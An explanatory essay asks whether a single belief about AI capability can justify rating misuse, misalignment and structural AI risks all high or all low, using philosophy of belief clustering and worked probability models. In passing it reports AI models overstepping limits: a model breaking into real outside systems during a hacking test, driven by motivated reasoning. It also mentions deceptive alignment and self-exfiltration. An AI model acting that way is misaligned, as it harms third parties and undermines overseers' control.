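# Can one belief about AI capability justify rating all AI risks high or all low?

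## The three kinds of risk and the pattern to be explained

Researchers often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by who or what is at fault. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment occurs when the system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Structural risk arises when competition and incentives push many people towards a bad result for which no single one of them is to blame. People often rate all three risks as likely or all three as unlikely, a tendency this report calls bundling.

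Suppose Nora puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI within twenty years at 20% from misuse, 15% from misalignment and 25% from structural causes, while Victor puts the same risks at 1%, 0.5% and 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of twenty or more for each risk, and time may show whose were closer. But even a stranger who knew nothing about AI might distrust both lists because Nora's numbers are all high and Victor's are all low, as if each had picked a side and chosen numbers to match. Has either of them made a mistake in reasoning simply by giving three similar answers?

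### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that rivals people across a wide range of tasks.) The paper groups risks together if similar safeguards work against them.

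Their definition of misuse requires that the user intentionally instruct the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Switzerland had its first confirmed cases of one kind of misuse, cyberattacks using AI agents, in November 2026. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice from the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attackers using agents that search for weak points, choose tools, evaluate the results, and plan and carry out the next step. Two days later the agency's director said there had been five attacks, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, though without major disruption. The clause about the developer's intent fits such cases awkwardly. As the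 NCSC points out, security specialists use the same kind of agent to probe networks for weaknesses, so a tool that breaks into a network may be doing what its developer built it to do. It is simpler to count as misuse any harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, whatever the developer intended.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose reason lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a recent case from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers gave the company's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately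 left its internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this case and some similar ones partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

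That is a fairly mild form of misalignment, since the model was working on its assigned task, though by means nobody had approved. Shah and colleagues worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want and deliberately disempowers them to reach it.

If the system does not know that its output will do damage, they call the result a mistake. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. Mistakes can be hard to distinguish from misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected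 them to the open internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation is making a mistake, while one that explains away signs that it isn't is closer to misaligned. Anthropic diagnosed motivated reasoning in the first three of these cases, which suggests that they were closer to misalignment.

Mistakes matter less than the other areas for the puzzle about Nora and Victor. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering can reduce them. They also observe that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so making AI systems more capable does much to prevent them, though each mistake can do more damage as systems act more on their own. A risk that shrinks as AI improves doesn't fit well with a pattern in which all the risks grow together.

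Structural risks, in the DeepMind scheme, arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who talk about misuse and accidents consider only the last step before a harm, using a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as an example. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched that system off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their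 unit.

The crash shows how incentives cause harm, but it fails the DeepMind test, at least on a literal reading, because one engineer might have saved a life by leaving the brake on. Rohin Shah, the scheme's lead author, gave a looser account in a comment under the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. In that account, calling a harm structural suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a cleaner example, though it is still hypothetical. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, that confidence would weaken, and even a state with purely defensive motives would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen even if the AI worked as intended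 and nobody misused it.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by Jess Whittlestone, goes further and treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk. If researchers publish a language model because their careers reward publication, and someone then uses it to mass-produce misinformation, the harm has a structural cause and is also misuse. The International AI Safety Report 2026 divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Its malfunctions category includes both unreliability and a possible loss of control over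 AI, so it covers most of what DeepMind splits between mistakes and misalignment.

Overlap between the kinds of risk can account for some bundling. If Nora thinks the story of the recruited criminal is likely, she has to add it to her figures for both misuse and misalignment, so some of the agreement between those figures comes from counting the same story twice.

### Three things that go by the name of correlation

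People who discuss the pattern often call AI risks "correlated". The word can mean at least three things here, and an argument that switches between them quickly goes wrong.

It can mean that the harms themselves are correlated events, which tend to happen together. Engineers who assess nuclear plants routinely deal with this. A report on risk models for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, discusses groups of components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share a purpose, a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. AI harms could share a cause too. If thieves stole a leading AI model, criminals might use it and governments might start to race each other in response, so a misuse disaster and a structural one would tend to happen in the same year.

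It can also mean that one person's uncertainty about one risk is tied to their uncertainty about another. For example, two pumps of the same make might be in different countries, where neither can affect the other. An engineer thinks that pumps of this make have either a 1% or a 9% chance of failing in a year, and considers the two equally likely, so the estimate for each pump is 5%. If a test then shows that the first pump's rate is 9%, the engineer's estimate for the second also rises to 9%, although only the engineer's knowledge has changed. Before the test, the chance that both pumps fail in the same year is the average of 1% squared and 9% squared, which is 0.41%, rather than the 0.25% given by multiplying 5% by 5%.

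Risk analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, equates it with the regulator's term "epistemic correlation". Analysts have a history of confusing it with other things, and Wilson and Hunt (2000) complained that their field misunderstood what counts as correlated data. They restricted the term to cases like the pumps, where the failure rate for two components comes from the same data, and argued that even there the standard calculation overstated the danger. If Nora's uncertainties were linked, a single piece of news, such as that AI progress had stalled for good, should lower all three of her figures.

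The remaining meaning is that estimates are correlated across people, so that those who give high numbers for misuse mostly give high numbers for the other two risks as well. This is bundling. It can be seen only in a group, because Nora's 15% is high only compared with figures like Victor's. Another meaning can also apply without it. A hundred forecasters who agreed on every number would show no bundling, even if they all expected the harms to happen together.

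The table shows how beliefs vary together across people, which may differ from how they are connected within any one person. *Emotions and motivation in mathematics education*, a review from a different field, warns that the two patterns can differ widely, and that data on the first support conclusions about the second only under conditions that rarely hold. Sometimes, though, the two agree. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021) followed people's beliefs about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines over time. The study calculated how strongly each pair of beliefs was associated, once ignoring which answers came from the same person and once taking account of it. The relative sizes of the associations matched almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 for food and 0.97 for vaccines, though their absolute sizes differed. Since neither topic is AI, the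 study only makes it reasonable to hope that a survey of many people can help us understand how one person reasons.

### The suspicion and the reply

The case against Nora and Victor starts from how different the three questions are. Whether criminals will do great damage with AI depends on the criminals, the police and how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves. Whether an AI system will have aims its developers did not intend depends on training methods. Whether rival companies or states will drive each other into disaster depends on politics and economics. Someone who worked through these questions patiently should end up worried about some risks and relaxed about others. Rating them all the same suggests some other influence, and an obvious candidate is the person's community. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), reviewing older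 work in psychology, describes how people take on the norms of their families, schools and religious communities and so acquire bundles of related beliefs. A community of AI worriers or AI sceptics could affect its members in the same way. Philosophers raise a more general version of this suspicion about anyone whose opinions on unrelated questions line up with a party's.

But the same review lists another source of bundles, which it calls perhaps the most fundamental: beliefs connect through their meanings, logic and people's understanding of what causes what. The three AI risks are connected in this way because they all depend on how much AI systems can do. A weak system is little use to a criminal, does limited damage if its aims are wrong, and gives rivals little reason to race. Safety engineers already reason this way. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, which holds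 that a system is safe because tests show that it could not cause severe harm, and they apply it to both misuse and misalignment. If tests stop showing this, the argument fails for both risks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes the International AI Safety Report as making the general point that significant gains in performance amplify potential risks. So if Nora expects very powerful AI and Victor expects modest tools, each may have reasoned carefully about every risk and still rated all three alike.

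The shared input is capability, meaning how much AI systems can do, across tasks, at a given date. The date matters because Nora and Victor may agree entirely about today's systems and disagree about those of 2040. For discussion, Shah and colleagues pick one level of capability, a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also warn that different severe harms need different capabilities, so the risks don't all begin at a single level. Capability also grows unevenly across tasks. According to IISD, the International AI Safety Report found that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A system that got much better at finding flaws in software but no better at laboratory biology would raise one misuse risk and leave another unchanged. Treating capability as a single quantity is therefore an assumption, and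 the reply works only as far as that assumption holds up when tested.

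## When a package of beliefs is suspicious and when it is not

Political opinions come in bundles too, and philosophers disagree about whether a person should worry about holding one. Huemer, in *Why people are irrational about politics* (2016), starts from the fact that political disagreements are widespread, strong and persistent, and concludes that most people are irrational about politics. Joshi (2020), in *What are the chances you're right about everything?*, concentrates on the bundles themselves. Joshi's examples come from American politics, but the argument is meant to hold wherever opinion splits into camps over enough unrelated questions. It runs as follows:

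1. Political opinions fall into two clusters, even though the questions are orthogonal, meaning that an answer to one gives no reason for any answer to another.
2. If the members of one cluster are right about all the questions that divide them, the members of the other are wrong about all of them.
3. No realistic psychology explains how a large group could be so consistently wrong about unrelated subjects.
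4. So probably neither cluster is right throughout, and members of both should hold their views less firmly.

As evidence that beliefs cluster, Joshi uses a survey by Simon Cullen, who asked 406 paid online participants how far they agreed with nine statements. These covered abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans. For comparison, the height and weight of male college students correlate at about 0.4. Joshi also reports a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation. It found one component, which explained 44.2% of the variation. If the nine answers were unrelated, it would have explained around 11%.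 A single left-right scale therefore accounts for much of the variation, but more than half remains unexplained, and plenty of people mix their views.

It is odd to find two clusters rather than one. If the public took a hard physics quiz, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter, because people who don't know an answer guess. *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden's reply to Huemer and Joshi, quotes Huemer making the same point, that we should expect people who are bad at finding the truth to hold beliefs that are at worst unrelated to it. To form a cluster of false answers, people would have to be what Joshi calls anti-reliable, meaning that they repeatedly land on the wrong answer.

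Joshi looks for a trait that could have this effect and finds none that clearly would. Low intelligence would only produce more guessing. Distrust of experts might produce consistent error, but neither American camp distrusts experts on every subject, since conservatives often agree with economists more than liberals do, and more liberals than conservatives believe in astrology. The most promising candidate is a difference in moral sensibility, such as how much weight people give to loyalty, authority and sanctity, but someone would still have to show whose sensibility is the better guide to the truth.

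The pressure to moderate grows with the number of unrelated questions, and Nora and Victor disagree about three risks rather than nine policies. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get all nine wrong once in 512 attempts, but all three wrong once in eight. So even if the AI risks were unrelated, one person's three matching answers would be weak evidence of a mistake. A population in which most people answered like either Nora or Victor would be much stronger evidence.

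A partisan can respond to Joshi's argument by becoming less confident, adopting less extreme versions of the same views, or seeking out the evidence that the other camp usually reads. Joshi doesn't recommend switching a few opinions to the other side for the sake of balance. Someone who chose political opinions by reading tea leaves might end up with an even mixture and escape the argument, but would still be irrational. Likewise, rating misuse high and misalignment low doesn't show that a forecaster has been careful.

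### One mistake, many wrong answers

A group can easily be wrong about many things if those beliefs all depend on one false premise. Joshi imagines an engineer who is designing a spacecraft to land on the moon and thinks lunar gravity is 2.62 metres per second squared, when it is 1.62. Every calculation that uses the figure will be wrong. She will think that a hovering lander needs about 62% more thrust than it does, and that a tool dropped from 100 metres lands in under 9 seconds when it would take about 11. The wrong figure explains all of these errors, so we don't need to suppose that she is drawn to falsehood. Similarly, if a libertarian wrongly believes that the state should provide little beyond police and courts, they will also be wrong about health care, unemployment insurance and housing.

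Joshi accepts the implication that if a single principle underlies every position on which two camps disagree, the clustering of their positions raises no special problem. Only the usual worries about disagreement and about irrelevant influences on people's beliefs remain.

According to the capability argument, AI risk is a case of this kind. If Victor is wrong to expect modest tools, that one error has lowered all three of his estimates, and Nora can think so without believing he is unusually prone to error. Victor can likewise think that Nora's estimates are all too high because she expects too much of the technology.

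However, the engineer's answer for thrust is too high, while her answer for falling time is too low. A shared premise can therefore explain why several answers are wrong, but not why they are all high or all low. One belief about AI capability would make all the risk ratings high or all low only if each risk also rises with capability, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

A proposed principle must also contribute substantially to the answers it is meant to explain. Joshi considers the idea that American liberals are united by giving priority to the worst off. Someone could hold that principle and still oppose a higher minimum wage because they think it destroys jobs for people with few skills. The principle alone doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on a disputed point in economics. Expecting powerful AI doesn't settle how high each AI risk is either,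 since a person might also expect developers to train the systems well, hospitals to defend themselves and governments to cooperate.

Still, caring about the worst off is no evidence about whether minimum wages help them, so that principle can lead to either policy. By contrast, if more capable systems make each kind of harm easier or worse, expecting such systems is a reason to raise all three estimates, even for someone whose other beliefs keep them low. Bundling is only a tendency, so a belief about capability can explain it without determining anyone's estimates.

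### Does the problem only move up a level?

Joshi warns that explaining a bundle of beliefs by the principles behind it can leave the principles themselves to be explained. If five principles underlie the nine political issues, somebody still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five. The same problem could arise for AI if Nora and Victor differ about more than capability. Suppose Nora also thinks that training methods are poor, defences weak and governments reckless, while Victor thinks the opposite on every count. Capability then explains only part of the pattern, and this new bundle of beliefs needs its own explanation.

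Two well-known views of AI's future show how hard it is to count the underlying beliefs. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will be more like electricity or the internet. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe both views as coherent and warn that anyone who mixes them may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they will more likely be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, so their conclusions, like the engineer's calculations, are right or wrong together.

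Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually even if capabilities keep advancing fast, because people, firms and institutions take a long time to adapt. That premise, rather than a forecast of capability, is central to their view. They told readers disappointed by GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, that a weak release was no reason to adopt their view. They also think people can keep AI systems under control without first solving misalignment, but they say a reader can coherently accept their claims about the economy and reject those about safety. So this package contains at least two beliefs besides any view of capability: that adoption is slow and that control is feasible.

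In their joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps agree that the result would not be normal at all if "strong AGI" arrived and went into use within a decade. By strong AGI they mean, roughly, AI that does virtually everything people do at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their framework to have failed or lost its use. The dispute about control also depends partly on how capable the systems are. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that methods other than alignment can help to manage weaker systems, but expect those methods to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

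Beliefs about capability can't explain all disagreement about AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. These estimates differed eightfold even though both groups thought "powerful" AI highly likely, but the groups may have disagreed about how powerful it would be or how soon it would come.

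On this evidence, a belief about capability reduces the number of separate things one camp must be wrong about, but still leaves more than one. Joshi thinks even a partial reduction helps, because the fewer orthogonal principles there are behind a disagreement, the weaker the case is against the people who hold them.

### What makes two questions orthogonal

Philosophers have tried to define "orthogonal" more exactly, and their definitions give different results for misuse and misalignment.

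Joshi calls issues orthogonal if your position on one "doesn't commit you to any particular position on the others". Misuse and misalignment are orthogonal by this test, because Nora could consistently expect criminals to do terrible damage with AI systems that never pursue an aim of their own. But Hedden objects that too many issues pass the test. Favouring publicly funded health care doesn't commit anyone to favouring publicly funded schools, yet the two opinions are plainly connected. Joshi's own example of a libertarian raises the same problem. Joshi says that the questions about health care and housing are related, although a person could oppose state health care and support housing subsidies without contradiction.

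Huemer defines unrelated beliefs in terms of evidence instead of commitment. Two beliefs are unrelated if neither, if true, would be evidence for or against the other. By this definition, beliefs about the risks of misuse and misalignment are related. If Victor learned from a reliable source that catastrophic misuse was likely, he might naturally infer that AI systems would be more powerful than expected, which is some reason to worry more about misaligned ones.

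Hedden thinks Huemer's definition counts too many subjects as related. Once people know that opinions come in clusters, a discovery on one subject can become evidence on any other. If the liberal answer on gun control were correct, that would be some evidence for the liberal answer on abortion, because it would suggest that liberals were the better-informed cluster. Likewise, a stranger who had seen only the two lists of AI risks, and then learned that Nora was right about misuse, would have reason to trust Nora's figure for misalignment too. That connection depends only on who believes what, and would exist even if the risks themselves were unconnected.

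Under one of Hedden's two replacement definitions, issues are orthogonal if adopting a position on one puts no rational pressure on a person to adopt a given position on the other. Whether misuse and misalignment count as orthogonal in this sense depends on why Nora rates misuse high. If she does so because she expects very capable systems, she is under pressure to rate misalignment higher too. If she does so because she has just learned that hospitals neglect to update their software, she is under no such pressure.

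Under the other replacement, two beliefs are orthogonal if they are probabilistically independent given only the evidence that bears directly on them, excluding evidence about who believes what. Learning that one is true then wouldn't change the probability of the other (*P*(*A* | *B*) = *P*(*A*)). For a person who is unsure how capable AI will become, misuse and misalignment aren't independent, as Victor's inference shows. For a person who already knows how capable it will be, that particular link disappears, so the same two questions can be orthogonal for one person and connected for another.

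Hedden leaves open whether these two replacements are equivalent. The answer matters little for Nora and Victor, because only Joshi's wording makes misuse and misalignment orthogonal regardless of a person's reasons and evidence, and it also makes orthogonal some questions that Joshi treats as connected. How strongly two questions are connected matters more. If the connection is weak, answering one should barely change a person's answer to the other, and that wouldn't justify figures as far apart as Nora's and Victor's on every risk.

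### Why a cluster might be a good sign

Hedden grants for the sake of argument that the political questions are orthogonal, but still denies that members of a cluster should feel embarrassed. One reason is that the losing side need not be anti-reliable. American liberals and conservatives agree that slavery should be illegal, that people of different races may marry and that the United States should not launch a nuclear strike on Britain. These no longer count as political questions because both sides get them right, so a list of disputed questions makes the losing side look worse than it is. The same goes for AI. In a joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agree that alignment is unsolved, that today's systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems and that developers should be open about their safety measures.

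Hedden's main reply is a simple model. In it, a million people think independently about ten yes-or-no questions, each with a 60% chance of getting any given question right. About 6,000 of them will get all ten right. About 4,000 will give any particular set of answers with a single error, and about 100 will get every answer wrong. A typical person gets only about six right, but these people are spread over hundreds of combinations, so the true combination is the most popular one and a cluster forms around it.

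Other clusters form because some people copy all their answers from an opinion leader. A leader with the same 60% competence gets about four of the ten questions wrong, so the followers form a cluster that differs from the one around the true answers on about four questions. The followers are as accurate on average as anyone else. If there are two clusters, one probably consists of followers and the other of independent thinkers whose answers are close to the truth. A person at the core of either cluster has about an even chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6% for an independent thinker picked at random.

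However, the result does little to support partisans' confidence on the questions they argue over. If both clusters give the same answer to a question, Hedden's model makes that answer almost certain. If they disagree, a person who knows only that there are two clusters should be about 50% confident, which is lower than the 60% they started with. Further evidence can raise that figure. Hedden's main example is direct evidence on the question, such as studies of how minimum wages affect employment. People can also ask themselves whether they worked out their views or took them from someone else. So Nora can stay confident that AI risk is high if the evidence about AI supports that view, but belonging to the group of people who hold it gives her no extra reason.

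The capability argument conflicts with the assumption in Hedden's model that whether a person gets one question right is independent of whether they get the next one right. Suppose instead that 60% of independent thinkers are right about capability, and that all their other answers follow from it. Then 60% are right about everything and the rest are wrong about everything, so two clusters appear without any leaders or followers. Members of a cluster learn nothing from being in it, because their three matching answers carry no more information than their one answer about capability. If AI opinions formed this way, Joshi, who takes a cluster as a bad sign, and Hedden, who takes it as a good one, would both be wrong.

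### From yes or no to probabilities

Both philosophers write about questions with right and wrong answers, while Nora and Victor give probabilities. Hedden shows that the model also works with more than two possible answers. With six, for example, people still cluster around the truth as long as each person is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

Probabilities raise a different difficulty because events seldom show which one was right. If twenty years pass without a catastrophe from misuse, Nora's 20% could still have been the best possible estimate. One solution is to treat the probability best supported by the available evidence as correct. Independent people's estimates might then scatter around that figure, if their errors were as likely to be too high as too low. This condition is stronger than requiring people to do better than chance. If everybody relied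 on the same misleading test of AI systems, their estimates would cluster tightly around the wrong number.

If Nora's confidence in her figures falls to one half, she thinks that her figures and Victor's are equally likely to be right, not that the chance of a catastrophe is 50%. Her estimates should then be the averages of the two lists: 10.5% for misuse, just under 8% for misalignment and 13% for structural risk. All three are lower than before and far higher than Victor's. Nora has moderated her estimates, as Joshi recommends, but she still has a bundle.

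The claim that no realistic psychology could make a group wrong about everything is also weaker for AI risk. Joshi's political statements have no common direction. Whether someone agrees that there are too many regulations or that the police are unfair has nothing to do with a general tendency to agree or to see danger. But estimates of AI risk all lie on a scale from safe to dangerous, so someone who is too relaxed about danger in general would rate all three risks too low. Joshi discusses a difference of this kind, in how strongly people respond to threats, and points out that it doesn't reveal who is mistaken, because the right level of alarm depends on how dangerous the world is.

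### Coherent and wrong

A package of beliefs can be consistent and still start from a bad premise. Joshi exempts libertarians and Marxists from the argument about clusters because their views may plausibly derive from one principle, but adds that a person might hold that principle only because a charismatic speaker preached it. People can adopt beliefs about AI capability just as carelessly, for instance out of loyalty to a group.

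People can also reason carefully and be wrong. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the tournament that produced the two extinction estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their short-term forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three tests of language models, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. A superforecaster who rated every AI risk low because they expected slow progress could have been consistent, and would now have a reason to raise every estimate.

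Track records do not yet show which cluster to trust. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the institute found almost no correlation between a forecaster's accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Many of those questions concerned other subjects, such as the price of hydrogen, so the result is weaker evidence about skill at forecasting AI. The groups' errors about AI progress are more relevant to the premise that Nora and Victor dispute, but someone who forecasts a mathematics contest accurately may still be wrong about what AI systems will be able to do in 2040.

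Basing all three estimates on one premise also makes a mistake in that premise more harmful. If Victor has underestimated capability, all three estimates are too low, and a government that relied on them would underprepare for criminals, faulty systems and international rivalry at the same time. If the estimates had unrelated errors, the government would probably be better prepared for at least one of these risks.

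## How a common cause makes estimates move together

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained how one cause can link two things that have no effect on each other. One of his examples is a small touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady each occasionally fall seriously ill. They tend to fall ill on the same night because they eat together and sometimes share tainted food.

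The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to the story. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% (17% of 17%) if the illnesses were unrelated.

Anyone who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%. But if they already know that the food was bad, her chance is 80% whether or not he is ill. If they know that the food was good, her chance is 10% either way. Two effects of a common cause become independent once we know whether the cause was present, which Reichenbach called screening off.

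According to Reichenbach's principle, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause. Each event is more likely when the cause is present than when it is absent. Once we know whether the cause is present, learning that one event occurred doesn't change the probability of the other.

The same reasoning applies to quantities that vary from person to person, such as estimates of risk. Here the common cause is a belief about AI capability instead of bad food. If that belief is all that links people's estimates, then among people who agree about capability, those who rate the risk of misuse high should be no more likely than the rest to rate the risk of misalignment high.

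The principle describes patterns and doesn't settle what happened in any one case. Even when both actors are ill, there is about a one in eight chance that the food was fine and they fell ill separately. Likewise, Nora's three high figures suggest that she expects powerful AI, but she may have a different reason for each.

### From one belief to three estimates

To see how a belief about capability feeds into estimates of risk, pick a date and divide the possible futures into a few levels of capability. A forecaster can give each level a probability, and can also say how likely a harm would be at that level. The second set of numbers is the forecaster's risk curve for that harm. The overall estimate is an average of the points on the curve, weighted by the probabilities of the levels:

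estimate of risk *k* = Σ *w*(*c*) × *f*ₖ(*c*)

Here *w*(*c*) is the probability that the person gives to capability level *c*, *f*ₖ(*c*) is the chance of harm *k* at that level, and Σ means summing over all levels. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so a coherent forecaster's estimates must satisfy it even if the forecaster has never thought about levels or curves. Each risk has its own curve, but every estimate uses the same weights *w*, so one belief about capability can change all the estimates.

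Suppose two forecasters, Walter and Ruth, use the same three curves. Walter gives low, middle and high capability probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, while Ruth gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. These invented numbers illustrate the formula.

| Risk | Chance at low capability | Chance at middle capability | Chance at high capability | Walter's estimate | Ruth's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1% | 5% | 20% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
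| Misalignment | 0.1% | 3% | 25% | 2.1% | 15.9% |
| Structural risk | 2% | 8% | 30% | 4.9% | 20.6% |

Walter's figure for misuse, for example, is 70% of 1%, plus 25% of 5%, plus 5% of 20%, which comes to 2.95%. Ruth's estimates are four to eight times as high as his. They disagree only about capability, though a reader who saw only the last two columns might place them in opposing camps. If they both learned that capability would be high, they would both give 20% for misuse, 25% for misalignment and 30% for structural risk.

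They also rank the risks differently. Walter thinks misalignment is the least likely of the three, while Ruth puts it above misuse. This is because the misalignment curve rises 250-fold from low to high capability, while the misuse curve rises 20-fold and the structural risk curve 15-fold. A shared cause can therefore make all of one person's estimates higher than another's even though the two people rank the risks differently.

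Walter gives high capability only a 5% chance, but it accounts for well over half of his misalignment estimate. If he raised that chance to 10% and lowered the chance of low capability by five points, all three of his risk estimates would rise: misalignment from 2.1% to 3.3%, misuse from 3.0% to 3.9%, and structural risk from 4.9% to 6.3%.

Ruth's estimates would be higher than Walter's on many other sets of curves too. The misuse curve starts at 1%, rises by 4 percentage points at the middle level, and rises by another 15 at the high level. A person's estimate is therefore 1%, plus 4 points times the chance they give AI of reaching at least the middle level, plus 15 points times the chance they give it of reaching the high level. Walter's chances are 30% and 5%, and Ruth's are 90% and 60%. On any curve that never falls, the person who gives the higher chance of reaching each level will have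 an estimate at least as high as the other person's.

In its exact form, the capability argument has two conditions. Each risk must become more likely as capability rises, and one person must think AI more likely than the other does to reach every level of capability. If the second condition fails, two people who agree on how likely each risk is at each level can still differ in both directions, with one giving higher estimates for some risks and lower estimates for others. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance to little progress, 80% to moderate progress and 0% to a great deal, while another gives 80%, 10% and 10%. The first thinks AI is more likely to make at least moderate progress, but the second thinks it is more likely to make a great deal. The first therefore has higher estimates for misuse (4.2% against 3.3%) and structural risk (6.8% against 5.4%), but a lower one for misalignment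 (2.4% against 2.9%).

Real forecasters won't share exactly the same curves. One may know how badly hospitals protect their computers, and another may have worked on training methods, so their estimates would differ even if they agreed about capability. Among forecasters who agreed about capability, an estimate of one risk still wouldn't help predict an estimate of another, as long as the differences in their curves were unrelated across risks. People with unusually high misuse curves, for example, must not also tend to have high misalignment curves.

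### Comparing people who agree about capability

If beliefs about AI capability are the common cause, ratings of different risks should not be correlated among people who share the same belief. Researchers rarely have enough people with identical beliefs to test this directly, so they estimate the result with a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two risk ratings after removing the part that beliefs about capability can account for.

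Suppose that estimates of misuse and misalignment correlate at 0.6 across a group, and that each correlates at 0.7 with people's beliefs about capability. Wermuth and Marchetti (2013) explain in *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* that if a common cause is the only link between two quantities and all the relationships are linear, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with the cause. Here that product is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is 0.11 lower than the correlation of 0.6 between the estimates.

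That 0.11 has to be rescaled, because people who agree about capability differ less in their estimates than people in general do. If *r* is the correlation between the two estimates, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with capability belief, the partial correlation is:

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

In the example, the residual correlation is 0.11 divided by 0.51, or about 0.22, so capability accounts for most of the bundling. If each estimate had correlated with capability at about 0.77, the residual would have been about zero. If each had correlated at 0.8, it would have been about −0.11, a sign that something else was pushing the two estimates in opposite directions.

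A correlation that remains after accounting for one common cause may come from a second. If sharing a draughty dressing room also makes the actors ill, their illnesses would still be correlated on nights when the food was good. A correlation can also remain because a survey asked about capability too crudely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a common cause has many possible values, lumping them into a few groups usually leaves some correlation within each group.

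For example, suppose researchers survey people only on how likely AI is to get beyond the low level. Walter would answer 30%. So would someone who gave 70% to low capability, 5% to middle and 25% to high. But that person's risk estimates would be two to three times Walter's, at 6.0% for misuse, 6.5% for misalignment and 9.3% for structural risk. The researchers would conclude that the two agree about capability, and might then attribute the difference in their risk estimates to temperament or politics.

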